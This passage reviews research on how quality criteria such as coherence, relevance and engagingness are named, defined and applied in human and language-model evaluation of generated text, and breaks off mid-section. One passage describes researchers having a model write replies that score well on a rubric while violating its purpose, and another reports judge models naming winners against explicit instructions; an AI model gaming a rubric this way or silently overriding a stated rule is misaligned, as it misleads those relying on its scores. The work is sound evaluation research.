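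The papers used 204 different names for the qualities they evaluated. To find out how many different qualities these names referred to, the team copied out each definition and each question put to evaluators. They also wrote paraphrases, including their best guess at what each evaluation had assessed. They then grouped the evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing and gave each group a standard name, which produced 71 "normalised quality criteria". They took no position on whether there is a single true concept of readability, for example, that everyone was trying to measure.

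Papers often used several names for the same aspect, so the 204 names reduced to 71 aspects. But they also used the same name for different aspects or combinations of aspects. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings, "readability" had ten and "coherence" had eight. In some papers, coherence meant that the content was logical or in the right order. In others, it meant that the text suited its linguistic context, that its content was appropriate, or that it was fluent and grammatical.

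The standard list still contains overlaps. It has no entry for relevance, and the closest is probably the goodness of an output's content relative to the input, which covers, for example, whether the text includes the important content. Appropriateness has four entries (in general, in form, in content, and in both), so some of the 71 aspects contain others. Appropriateness of content also overlaps with coherence, since one of its example questions is whether a generated question is "coherent with other generated questions".

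Howcroft and colleagues also found fifty questions to evaluators that each referred to two or more aspects. Three of these combined appropriateness with the goodness of the content relative to the input. Evaluators have to decide how much weight to give each part of such a question, and different evaluators may weigh the parts differently.

The figure of 71 is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed on the choice of aspect. The team tested agreement twice, each time on ten papers from outside the collection. In the second test, Krippendorff's alpha for the choice of aspect was 0.12 across all nine annotators, 0.19 when they worked in pairs, and 0.25 among the five who agreed most, all not far above chance. The team then revised the guidelines again and annotated all 165 papers, but reported no further test. They attribute the low agreement partly to the papers' lack of information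 and partly to cases where one name seemed to cover several aspects.

A different team could therefore have counted 50 aspects or 100. Some of the 15 readings of "fluency" may also reflect differences between annotators rather than between papers. The counts of missing definitions depend much less on interpretation, and they are high enough to be a problem on their own. If nine specialists with detailed guidelines can't agree on what a published evaluation measured, a judge model given only the aspect's name is in no better position to tell.

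### Why people merge aspects

Finch and Choi's survey is smaller but easier to check, because it prints the definitions side by side. It covers 20 papers on open-ended chatbots, nearly all from 2018 to 2020. Those papers used 21 differently worded aspects for human evaluation, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. The names were sometimes misleading; one paper used "consistency" to mean that the reply was fluent and grammatical.

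Finch and Choi merged six of the names: relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic and sensibleness. They headed the group "Turn Coherence" but called the resulting aspect relevance, and defined it as being on topic with the immediate dialogue history. The merger makes sense for definitions that are nearly paraphrases of one another, but it drops the requirement that a reply be logical. The contradictory reply about the coach would have failed at least two of the original definitions, although it is on topic.

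After further mergers they had eight aspects, whose definitions they thought overlapped little or not at all. Appropriateness is no longer one of the eight, but it is still part of how two others are worded. Emotional understanding requires an *appropriate* emotional reaction, and proactivity requires moving the conversation along *appropriately*. A reply that cheerfully changes the subject after bad news could lose marks on both. This overlap remains because it is hard to describe good conversation without some word for fitting the situation.

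For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who research, build or evaluate text generators, and surveyed 61. They concluded that people may merge aspects when they don't share an understanding of the words, or when the concepts themselves are unclear. One interviewee had heard from linguists that fluency and grammaticality are clearly distinct, but thought most people in language processing didn't know the difference. Another found that many of the descriptive terms overlap, which is especially noticeable when rating texts by hand.

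Merging criteria can be unfair as well as imprecise. Zhou and colleagues point out that people often equate grammaticality with the rules of mainstream US English, which penalizes text in African American Language or Appalachian English. If evaluators also treat fluency as grammaticality, they penalize the same text twice.

People also merged aspects with their measures. When asked what makes a text generator good, one interviewee named perplexity, a statistic based on how well a model predicts text. Published papers do something similar with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Yang and colleagues found that different papers used BLEU as evidence of coherence, relevance, or keeping the source's content.

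These interviews are better evidence of how merging happens than of how often. Participants were recruited partly by word of mouth, and the clearest remarks come from two people, one of whom was talking about fluency rather than coherence, relevance or appropriateness. In the survey, 55% of respondents ranked existing standards and practices among the top three things that guide their evaluations, so vague names may persist because earlier papers used them.

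### Why correlated scores don't prove overlap

Coherence and relevance scores can correlate strongly even if they measure different qualities, because good systems tend to be good at several things.

Suppose a weak model writes four texts whose coherence and relevance scores are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and a strong model writes four with (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 5). Within each model, a text's coherence score doesn't help to predict its relevance score. Yet Spearman's correlation across all eight texts is 0.8, entirely because the strong model scores higher on both aspects. Comparing texts from one model at a time removes this effect, although some of that model's texts may still score higher on both aspects because they answer easier prompts.

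The evaluator can also cause scores to correlate. A *halo* occurs when an overall impression, or the impression of one aspect, influences the scores for other aspects. Finch and Choi's own data may contain one. One of them rated 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university competition for chatbots, on all eight aspects. Conversations with an overall score of 1 averaged 1.94 for relevance and 2.33 for engagingness, while those with an overall score of 4 averaged 3.89 and 3.86. Relevance and engagingness rose together, but few people would conclude that being on topic is the same as being engaging.

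The users in these conversations also gave overall scores. When conversations are grouped by the users' scores instead of the expert's, average relevance rises less, from 2.20 for conversations scored 1 to 3.40 for those scored 4. A halo effect would explain the difference, because the link is stronger when the same person gives both scores. But the users and the expert barely agreed on overall quality (Cohen's kappa was 0.13), so they may have valued different things.

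Grammaticality fell slightly as the expert's overall score rose. Finch and Choi think this is probably because better conversations tended to be longer, which gave the chatbot more chances to make a mistake. Conversation length can therefore create a correlation between two aspects with unrelated definitions.

A low correlation between two criteria doesn't prove that they are independent. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes an analysis of summaries from 2004 in which language quality had almost no correlation with coverage of the source, even though good language was a precondition for high coverage. This can happen because garbled summaries can't convey much, while the amount conveyed by well-written ones can range from very little to a lot.

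Texts that should score differently on two aspects provide better evidence. If evaluators give the contradictory coach reply a low score for coherence and a high one for relevance, they can tell the two apart, however strongly the scores correlate in ordinary data. If they lower both scores, there are at least two possible explanations. Their judgment of one aspect may have influenced their score for the other (a halo effect), or the definitions they are using may overlap. The only way to tell which is to check the definitions. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on judge models.

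### Naming in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews give little reason to think that the names have become more consistent. Four years after Howcroft's survey, Belz, Mille and colleagues wrote in *QCET* that researchers still used widely differing names and definitions. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) warn again, citing earlier work, that two experiments with the same named aspect may not have evaluated the same thing. They offer a taxonomy of standard names as a remedy. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2026), Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues report both one name for different qualities and different names for one quality, but the 122 studies they reviewed go up only to 2021.

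The newest large count is from Yang and colleagues, who extracted 7,418 differently written aspect names from papers published between 2020 and 2025. This count is not directly comparable with Howcroft's 204, because it comes from a far larger collection and treats "fluency" and "Fluency" as separate names. When a language model matched the names against the 111 aspects in the QCET taxonomy, at least 5,111 had no strong match, though some of these were extraction errors.

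The model received only the names, without their definitions, so it could group different names for one quality but could not detect when two papers used "relevance" for different things. The extended taxonomy also combines engagingness with interestingness, and empathy with emotional appropriateness. This makes counting easier, but these are some of the mergers that make scores hard to interpret. None of these reviews applies Howcroft's close reading of definitions to papers from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence suggests that the inconsistency continues but does not show whether it has grown or shrunk.

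The overlap probably matters more than it used to. Reiter (2026) observes in *NLG Evaluation* that text from language models is almost always fluent and readable, which makes readability less useful to evaluate. Researchers now put more emphasis on accuracy, omissions and appropriateness to the context. Appropriateness is harder to define than coherence or relevance because its meaning depends on the whole situation.

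Individual projects can still keep their own aspects distinct. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of how to evaluate Russian-speaking language models, five of the authors made 231 pairwise comparisons to check that their aspects were independent. Their average agreement was 0.72, and they concluded that the aspects do not intersect. This check was stricter than those in most of the papers above, although the people who made the comparisons had also contributed to the project. The result applies only to that project's aspects, and another study may still use "coherence" to mean something else.

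## The view that the meaning should be written down first

The obvious response to eight meanings of "coherence" is to choose one and write it down before anyone scores a text. The main argument is that people can only criticize a definition they can see. For example, a developer who learns that a reply got a 2 for engagingness because it asked no question can object that a reply can be engaging without one.

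In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) regard one judge model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators, so a team that hasn't written down its criterion hasn't fully specified its evaluator. In their example, a judge model scores replies on whether they are "helpful, factual, and clear". It may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window, although the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

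Researchers often neglect to write down what a quality means, even when the evaluators are people. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) found in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* that only 202 of 677 conference papers on evaluation tasks (29.84%) released the instructions they gave to evaluators. They searched by keyword, so they may have missed some. Of the instructions they found for text generation, 77.09% had at least one defect, most often an ambiguous definition or an unexplained rating scale. One set asked people to pick the better of two image captions and told them this was "your subjective judgement".

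People who want the meaning written down disagree about what to write. Some want standard definitions for the whole field, while others would replace each aspect with a list of things a reader can check.

### A standard vocabulary

The most developed standard is QCET, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) derives 114 standard aspects from 933 published evaluations. A longer description from later that year lists 111.

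Belz and colleagues work out what an evaluation measures by asking what makes one system better than another in that evaluation. In one of their examples, eight people booked flights through a dialogue system, and in another, 200 people searched the web. The tasks and numbers of users were very different, but both experiments recorded how long people took. In each, the better system was the one that let people finish sooner, so both experiments measured task completion speed.

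The taxonomy then sorts each aspect by three questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What does the evaluator compare the text with? (frame of reference) | Nothing else; the input; a target text; or something outside the system, such as a user or a style guide |
| Does the scale have a good end? (type) | *Correctness*: yes, and a perfect text has no errors. *Goodness*: yes, but nobody can say in general what a perfect text looks like. *Feature*: it depends on the purpose |
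| Which side of the text counts? (aspect) | Form, content, or both together |

Spelling accuracy, for example, concerns the text alone, is a matter of correctness, and applies only to form. Complexity is a feature, because a developer may want simple texts for one purpose and complex ones for another. (Belz and colleagues call each entry a "quality criterion" and use "aspect" only for the last question.)

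### Where "coherent" and "engaging" belong

In QCET, coherence is a type of goodness that applies to content and concerns the text alone. The contents of a more coherent text hang together better. Coherence has two narrower entries below it, one for ordering the content sensibly and one for linking its parts, for instance with connectives and pronouns. Belz and colleagues consider each necessary but not sufficient for coherence.

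Writing the meaning down first would settle much of the confusion over the replies to the stranded traveller. The contradiction about the full coach belongs under internal consistency, which has its own entry. The octopus reply fails on relevance to the input, and the rude reply fails on appropriateness, which depends on the situation or audience. A researcher who asks whether a reply is relevant to the previous message is measuring relevance, even if the paper calls it coherence.

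The name, the definition and the question put to evaluators often don't match, and when they don't, Belz and colleagues go by the question. For example, one evaluation of "naturalness" asked people whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, so they classify it as native-speaker likeness. Naturalness in QCET depends on the context, since "Is your bank account overdrawn?" is good English but would be odd in the middle of cooking instructions.

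"Engaging" is harder to place because none of the 111 entries has that name. The nearest entry depends on what a researcher means by the word, and the following placements are a matter of interpretation:

| What "engaging" means | Nearest entry in QCET | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Users enjoy the conversation | Effect on user emotion | Feature |
| Users are happy with the chatbot and come back | User satisfaction | Goodness |
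| Users keep talking for longer | Interaction completion speed | Feature |
| The chatbot comes across as fun | Detectability of a speaker's trait | Feature |
| Replies are varied | Diversity | Feature |

The last of these concerns only the text, while the others also need a user or an observer. Most of them are also features, so a researcher has to state which end of the scale is better. Belz and colleagues note that faster completion is often better, but that some developers want to keep users interacting for as long as possible. A researcher can report an engagingness score of 4.2 without stating which of these they want.

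The version that Yang and colleagues extended to 117 entries would hide some of these differences again, because it merges engagingness with interestingness.

### What datasheets add

A taxonomy is only useful if researchers report enough detail for someone to classify their work. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* is a form for recording that detail. Researchers fill in a block of questions for each aspect, up to ten, and report the same three properties as in QCET. Other questions cover the number of evaluators, their training, what they saw on the screen, and how the researcher processed their answers.

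*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that a researcher can fill in most of the form before running the study. This guards against choosing a definition to suit the results. For example, if a new chatbot asks more questions than the old one but tells fewer interesting facts, a researcher who has already seen the results could favour the new chatbot by defining engagingness as asking questions.

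The form takes considerable work to complete, and it can't make a vague question precise. A researcher who asks "How engaging is this reply?" can fill in every box truthfully and still leave evaluators to decide what the question means. But a reader of the form will at least know that the evaluators had to decide.

Belz and colleagues suggest that regulators could use standard aspects as well. If a law requires developers to evaluate accuracy, the regulator has to know whether a developer's test measures the kind of accuracy the law covers. Both could refer to the same entry in the taxonomy.

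### Could the standard meaning be the wrong one?

A field can agree on a definition that misses what people care about. QCET is deliberately descriptive. Belz and colleagues group what researchers already measure and, where possible, use the most common name for it. They think it would be very hard to justify objectively how people should evaluate. They removed their own ideas for new entries when they couldn't find a published evaluation that used them, so the taxonomy has the same gaps as the research it describes. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot makes frightened patients feel less alone might settle for a standard aspect that is only close to what it wants to measure.

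The definitions can also contain too little information to guide an evaluator. To keep aspects separate, Belz and colleagues avoid defining one with words that name another, so they define fluency by saying that a better system produces more fluent output. A judge model would learn almost nothing from this beyond the name. In the accompanying note, they explain more helpfully that fluent text flows well and doesn't make the reader stop abruptly.

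Even the place of coherence isn't completely clear. The published paper's code for coherence and the longer description both classify it as content, but the paper's text gives it as an example of an aspect that depends on both form and content. The inconsistency is probably a slip, but it could affect the score of a summary whose ideas are in a good order and whose wording makes them hard to follow.

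Defenders can reply that a standard is meant to make evaluations comparable, and that researchers can skip entries that don't suit them or add new ones. Writing a definition down also lets critics dispute it separately from the scores, as Adcock and Collier wanted.

This reply is strong for published research, because much of the purpose of such research is to compare results. It is weaker for a company that only wants to know whether its own users like its chatbot, because the company gains little from using the same definition as everyone else.

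Getting people to apply the standard in the same way is the greater practical difficulty. Belz and colleagues admit that the earlier list of 71 aspects was unwieldy and hard to learn, and built an interactive tool to help. Specialists who used that list mostly disagreed about which aspect a paper had evaluated. QCET has a clearer structure, but the naturalness example shows that classification can still depend on a close reading of a single question.

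### Labelling behaviours instead of scoring aspects

Other researchers ask narrower questions instead of defining broad words. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) introduced ABC-Eval, short for Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation. Annotators mark whether a particular behaviour is present in each chatbot reply. In a conversation with three chatbot replies, the labels for "incorrect fact" might be 1, 0, 0 and those for "self-contradiction" 0, 0, 1, so the chatbot's rate for each behaviour would be one in three.

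The ABC-Eval team collected candidate behaviours from earlier research, piloted the instructions, and used a validation study to decide which labels to keep. The procedure splits 16 labels across eight annotation tasks, so an annotator looks for only a few behaviours at a time. The team expected yes-or-no labels on single replies to be more reliable and more informative than ratings on a scale or comparisons between chatbots. They also refined earlier error categories to improve annotator agreement.

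*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) describes the resulting data, which consist of 400 conversations between university students and one of four chatbots. Crowd workers trained on three prepared conversations and had to identify the behaviour accurately before they could join the project. A subset of 1,634 replies from 108 conversations has two rounds of labels, so one annotator can be checked against another.

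Raw agreement on yes-or-no labels can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark five out of 100 replies as self-contradictory, but only two replies are marked by both. They agree on 94 replies, yet Krippendorff's alpha is only about 0.37, because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both annotators rarely say yes.

Narrow questions can also contain vague words. One ABC-Eval label applies when a reply "inappropriately repeats information presented earlier in the dialogue", so an annotator must decide when repetition is appropriate, as it may be when a user seems to have missed something. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a simpler example from earlier research. Annotators who are asked "Is there a dog in this image?" are left unsure whether to count a toy dog, a wolf or a partly visible dog.

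The proposed remedy is to have some annotators look for ambiguous cases, decide how to label a few of them, and add those to the instructions as examples. This is easier for narrow questions, since a disagreement about wolves takes one sentence to resolve, while one about engagingness may never be resolved. But Elangovan and colleagues warn that instructions with too much detail are hard to remember, and can slow annotators down or reduce their agreement.

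### A checklist for each item

ABC-Eval applies the same labels to every conversation, whereas some recent benchmarks have a separate checklist for each task or question. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three kinds of rubric. A *holistic* rubric gives one overall judgment, an *analytic* rubric gives a score for each of several aspects, and an *atomic* rubric consists of yes-or-no conditions. They class Liu and colleagues' prompts as analytic and HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark for health, as atomic. Each HealthBench item has its own conditions, which the judge model applies to the final reply, not to any reasoning that led to it.

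Harvey LAB, a benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks, shows how specific the conditions can be. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes a task in which a model reads eight documents about a vendor and writes a memo for a procurement committee. The checklist for this task has 73 conditions. One requires the executive summary to include the total contract value of $43.2 million, and a memo either passes or fails.

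This condition serves as a relevance score without using the word "relevance". The expert who wrote the checklist has already decided what matters to the committee, so the judge model only has to look for it. Anyone who disagrees with the result can point to a particular line of the checklist.

### What a checklist leaves out

Breaking a word into checks can lose what made the word useful. *MetricMate*, by Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, describes a tool that helps people write criteria for judge models, and suggests splitting "friendliness" into checks such as "the use of greetings" and "friendly tone". Greetings are easy to check for, but a very cold message can begin with "Hello". "Friendly tone" is closer to what people mean, but it leaves "friendly" undefined.

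Empathy has the same problem. A checklist for the reply to the grieving user might require condolences, a named emotion and an open-ended question. The reply "I am sorry for your loss. You must be feeling sad. How does that make you feel?" meets all three but sounds like a form letter. Adding a condition that the reply must not sound like a form letter brings back the kind of judgment that the checklist was supposed to replace.

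Chen and colleagues observe that yes-or-no conditions come most naturally in areas such as factual accuracy and following instructions, where an evaluator can verify each item objectively. The success of a checklist for legal memos is therefore weak evidence that one would work for engagingness.

Even in law, lists can be very incomplete. Karkehabadi and colleagues had a language model write checklists for four legal tasks and compared them with checklists by senior professionals. The model's full pool of suggestions covered 87.6% of the professionals' conditions, but coverage fell to 34.9% when an automatic ranking cut the pool to 60 conditions, about as many as the professionals had written. The ranking favoured suggestions that resembled many others, so it could easily drop a rare but important condition. A judge model could apply such a list perfectly and still not check for the missing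 conditions.

The gap suggests that choosing what belongs on a checklist is harder than coming up with items for it. The evidence covers only four tasks and one simple ranking method, so it doesn't show that automatic checklists must fail. A language model was also used to decide which conditions matched, and no person checked the results.

Defenders of this view respond by testing a rubric and repairing it. Roy and colleagues have one model write replies meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model, which isn't shown the score, classifies each high-scoring reply as a genuine success or an exploit. The researchers then revise the criterion, for example by adding a list of things not to reward. The share of attempts that successfully exploited the criterion fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with little change in agreement between judge models.

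Over a third of the attempts still worked. The test also relies on the second model knowing the criterion's purpose, which may be what nobody has managed to write down. Roy and colleagues say agreement can't replace such a test, because judge models can agree on a flawed interpretation.

### Criteria that change once people see outputs

Writing the meaning down first assumes that people already know what they mean. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked six people, four of them software engineers, to write criteria for a chatbot that collects information from hospital patients. They reviewed 50 patient messages with the chatbot's replies. They usually started with criteria based on their own experience, then added or changed some when the replies didn't fit.

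One participant knew at once that a reply containing "it sucks" was wrong, but struggled to say which general rule it broke. Participants also disagreed about sympathetic remarks, such as the chatbot saying it was sorry the patient felt unwell. One thought these wasted time, while two others welcomed them as a sign of empathy. A standard definition of empathy would not resolve this, because they disagreed about whether a hospital intake chatbot should show it.

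Gebreegziabher and colleagues connect the revisions with *criteria drift*, a term from 2024 work by Shankar and colleagues for how people redefine their criteria as they see more outputs. If people need to see outputs to know what they want, a definition written before the study may be precise but wrong. If the definition is written halfway through, the early and late scores no longer mean the same thing.

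Six people can't show how common this behaviour is, but it is easy to believe. It is a good reason to keep revising written criteria, but a weaker reason to leave them unwritten, because unwritten standards can drift too, and then nobody can tell which scores came before the change. A team can read a sample of outputs, revise its criteria until they stop changing, and then keep the wording fixed while scoring a fresh set. One of the six participants wanted to keep numbered versions of the criteria to try out different priorities.

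### When the criteria conflict

Even a complete list of clear criteria may not determine which text is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. Reply A mentions walking and the bus, and says that walking is free but the bus is faster for longer trips. Reply B gives one short recommendation. Each meets two of the four criteria:

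| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for reply A** | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Total for reply B** | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Nobody disputes the ones and zeros, but the winner depends on the weights, and the rubric doesn't give any. To state this generally, let *x* be 1 for a criterion that only A meets, −1 for one that only B meets, and 0 otherwise. With weights *w*, A's lead over B is:

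lead = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ

The rubric supports a winner only if the same candidate leads under every weighting the rubric allows. Here the lead ranges from +0.4 to −0.4 depending on the weighting, so the rubric does not support a winner. Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for cases where a judge model names a winner anyway without stating the extra assumption it needs.

Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, tests for this with simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each pair of answers has results on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity, and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judge models saw only which answer was ahead on each criterion, not the answers themselves, so misreading a text couldn't cause errors. The instructions in the prompt were to name a winner only if one answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none,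 and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

Six open-weight models without reasoning made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner or the 289 equal pairs. But they named an unsupported winner on 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict. Many of these choices changed when the two answers swapped places. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, it always chose the one ahead on more criteria, although the prompt had forbidden deciding by majority vote.

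Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. In a further test covering every possible combination of results, three models with reasoning broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. This is good evidence for the defenders, because it shows current models can follow a written rule for conflicts very reliably.

Judge models do less well without a written rule. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger reasoning model, the actual answers from 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 trials. Without a rule for trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

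### Writing down the trade-offs too

Defenders can accept all of this and conclude that the rubric should include the trade-offs. Pan and colleagues propose that evaluators first determine which verdicts the rubric supports, then state any extra assumption they use to decide the rest, and separately check the verdicts against people's choices.

The declaration can give a range for each weight instead of an exact value. In a dataset of human comparisons with four criteria, Pan and colleagues allowed each criterion any weight from 0.20 to 0.40. If a reply is ahead on three criteria and behind on one, its lead is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so it wins under every permitted weighting. A team that cares more about safety could let its weight go up to 0.55. A reply that is behind only on safety might then lose by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the rubric no longer determines a winner and the team can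 send the case to a person.

The range from 0.20 to 0.40 raised the share of comparisons with a verdict from 78.0% to 80.5%. The new verdicts contradicted people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for cases without a conflict. This higher rate of disagreement seems acceptable, although the gain in verdicts is small.

Many people can't state their weights. For a second dataset, Pan and colleagues inferred acceptable weights from up to four earlier choices by each rater. The additional verdicts contradicted the rater's later choices in 16 of 106 cases (15.1%). For two of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted the earlier choices.

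The same dataset shows how much a rule for trade-offs leaves undecided. Raters compared replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. When Pan and colleagues applied the no-conflict rule to a rater's own judgments on the three criteria, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied it to the average judgments of the other three raters instead, the result contradicted the rater's overall preference in 28.8%.

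A halo effect may explain part of this gap, but raters may also have meant different things by "helpful". Judge models have a similar problem. On pairs where four people agreed about all three criteria and the criteria conflicted, four reasoning models named a winner in 36% to 86% of valid trials, despite the explicit rule. In each of these trials, the model had followed the rule but had judged the replies differently from the four people on at least one criterion.

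## The view that the judge model can supply the meaning

Some researchers leave the meaning of an aspect to the judge model. Some of them probably haven't thought about it, but there is a serious argument for doing so. People who can't state their criteria or weights can often still tell which reply is better, like the participant who objected to "it sucks" before finding a rule against it.

The argument starts with people's ability to use words they cannot define. Someone can recommend an interesting documentary, and a friend can understand the recommendation, although neither could define "interesting". People also use this ability to test definitions. "A reply is engaging if it asks a question" is a bad definition because we can all think of dull questions and engaging statements. A judge model that already uses the word competently may not need a definition, and a poor one could make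 its scores worse.

A language model has plausibly acquired much of this competence. Its training text contains a vast number of reviews, arguments and recommendations in which people call things interesting, dull, kind or cold. It may also have learned how the meaning of these words changes with context. An interesting maths problem, for example, has little in common with an interesting date. Li and colleagues list the ability to adjust criteria to the task as an advantage of judge models over fixed metrics, but also as a challenge, because models can find it hard to adapt their standards to a particular field.

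A single judge model also interprets a term more uniformly than a changing group of raters does. SummEval's crowd workers and experts had the same instructions, yet their average scores were almost uncorrelated. A judge model that interprets fluency slightly oddly might still rank a thousand summaries more consistently than ten people who each interpret it differently.

Asking only for an overall preference also avoids having to divide quality into parts with doubtful boundaries. Howcroft's specialists struggled to agree on such parts, while Mehri and Eskenazi's annotators agreed most on Overall Quality.

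### How a prompt hands over the definition

LLM-Eval, Lin and Chen's method, leaves the meaning of each aspect almost entirely to the model. The researcher lists each aspect's name and score range in a machine-readable format. The prompt combines this list with the conversation, the reply being scored and sometimes a reference reply written by a person.

The form doesn't explain how "content" differs from "relevance" or "appropriateness". Lin and Chen warn that scores may be inaccurate if the model misinterprets the form, but when the form only names an aspect, it is hard to say what would count as a misinterpretation. A reference reply could hint at what good content looks like, but in their main test on several aspects, adding one lowered the average correlation with human ratings from 0.378 to 0.369.

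G-Eval, Liu and colleagues' method, leaves less to the model. The researcher describes the task, gives a short definition of the aspect, and adds the heading "Evaluation Steps:". The model then writes a procedure for applying the definition. It scores the text using a second prompt that combines all of this with the text.

The steps are useful because a researcher can read them and notice, for example, that the model has included coverage of the main topic under coherence. But the scores may not depend much on the steps. When Liu and colleagues removed them from GPT-4's prompt, the Spearman correlation between its scores and SummEval's coherence ratings fell only from 0.582 to 0.564, and the drops for the other three aspects were about as small. So the steps probably don't fully describe what GPT-4 took coherence to mean. Even when a prompt defines an aspect, the model may rely mostly on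 the aspect's name.

Pairwise prompts can also leave the judge model to decide how much each quality counts. The simplest would ask only which reply is better, but published prompts often add a list of qualities. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025), GPT-4 rates two assistants after considering helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The list doesn't define depth or creativity, or specify whether a deep reply should beat a creative one.

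The pairwise prompt in *PopAlign* (2024) has the judge model write its own answer first and compare both assistants' answers with it. The model then considers whether the assistants' answers are helpful, which the prompt explains as responding correctly or following the instructions, and whether they are relevant and concise. The model's own answer becomes part of the standard. A model that would have sent condolences to the grieving user might mark down a reply that asks about the car.

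Researchers also use these methods for sensitive aspects. In *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4 scores AI therapists on empathy, logical coherence and guidance, and picks the better of two therapists. The researchers justify this partly by citing earlier studies that used GPT-4 as a judge in fields such as medicine and mathematics and found that it agreed closely with people. Agreement in those fields is weak evidence that GPT-4 can judge empathy, so the researchers were sensible to hire two psychotherapists as evaluators as well.

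### From early correlations to newer judges

In 2023, the evidence for this view consisted mainly of correlations with human ratings. LLM-Eval with Claude v1.3 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.378 across ratings of appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance, compared with 0.310 for the best earlier metric in the comparison.

These results provide little evidence about the vaguest aspects. On another dataset, Lin and Chen had the model score engagement and interestingness, but they compared only its overall scores with people's. On a dataset of empathetic conversations, they used people's ratings of relevance rather than empathy. The model could have interpreted empathy strangely without affecting the published correlations.

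Liu and colleagues tested engagingness, and their judge models agreed with people more closely on it than on the other three dialogue aspects. Spearman's correlation was 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for GPT-4, compared with 0.47 for the best earlier metric. However, the prompt reused the annotators' dull-or-interesting scale almost unchanged, so the agreement may show only that the models could follow a definition, not that they understood the word.

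Newer judges are very good at some kinds of comparison and much weaker at others. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models. The largest, Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, chose the same reply as the reference label in 93.5% of test pairs from JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness. Its agreement was 64.0% on a sample of users' choices from the chatbot comparison site LMArena and 59.6% on a dataset of Reddit replies. Random choices would match about half the time.

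These percentages suggest that a strong judge can often identify a correct answer but is only moderately good at predicting which acceptable reply someone will like. People disagree about such replies, so even an ideal judge would score well below 100%. The percentages are not comparable with the 2023 correlations.

### What "better" means to a judge model

Two judges may choose different replies because they detect different qualities in them, or because they detect the same qualities but weight them differently. To separate these explanations, Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets and asked each of the 21 judges which reply in a pair was better overall.

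They also asked which reply had more of each of 87 attributes. These include interestingness, empathy, coherence, relevance, depth, friendliness and elaboration, but not engagingness. The judges answered each question separately, then again with the replies in the opposite order, which took 182.7 million calls. An answer counted only if it was the same in both orders.

The team then estimated how strongly each attribute predicted a judge's overall choices, using a logistic regression:

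P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + Σ wₖ × dₖ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *d* is 1 if the judge finds more of attribute *k* in reply A, −1 if it finds more in reply B, and 0 if it gives no stable answer. The weight *w* is the attribute's influence, and *b* is a constant. Suppose A is more interesting and B is more direct. A judge with a weight of 0.9 for interestingness, 0.4 for directness and no constant would choose A with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%. If the weights were swapped, the probability would be about 38%.

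Judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed on the winner. Among 19 judges, two that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that counted. (Cao and colleagues left out the two smallest models here, because they chose the second reply about 80% of the time whatever it contained.)

The weights differed more. They were very stable within each judge, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B, from the next generation of the same family, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. For every attribute except depth and friendliness (85 of 87), the differences between judges were larger than estimation noise would usually produce.

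The following figures cover all 21 judges. A weight of 1 is the average size across the 87 attributes.

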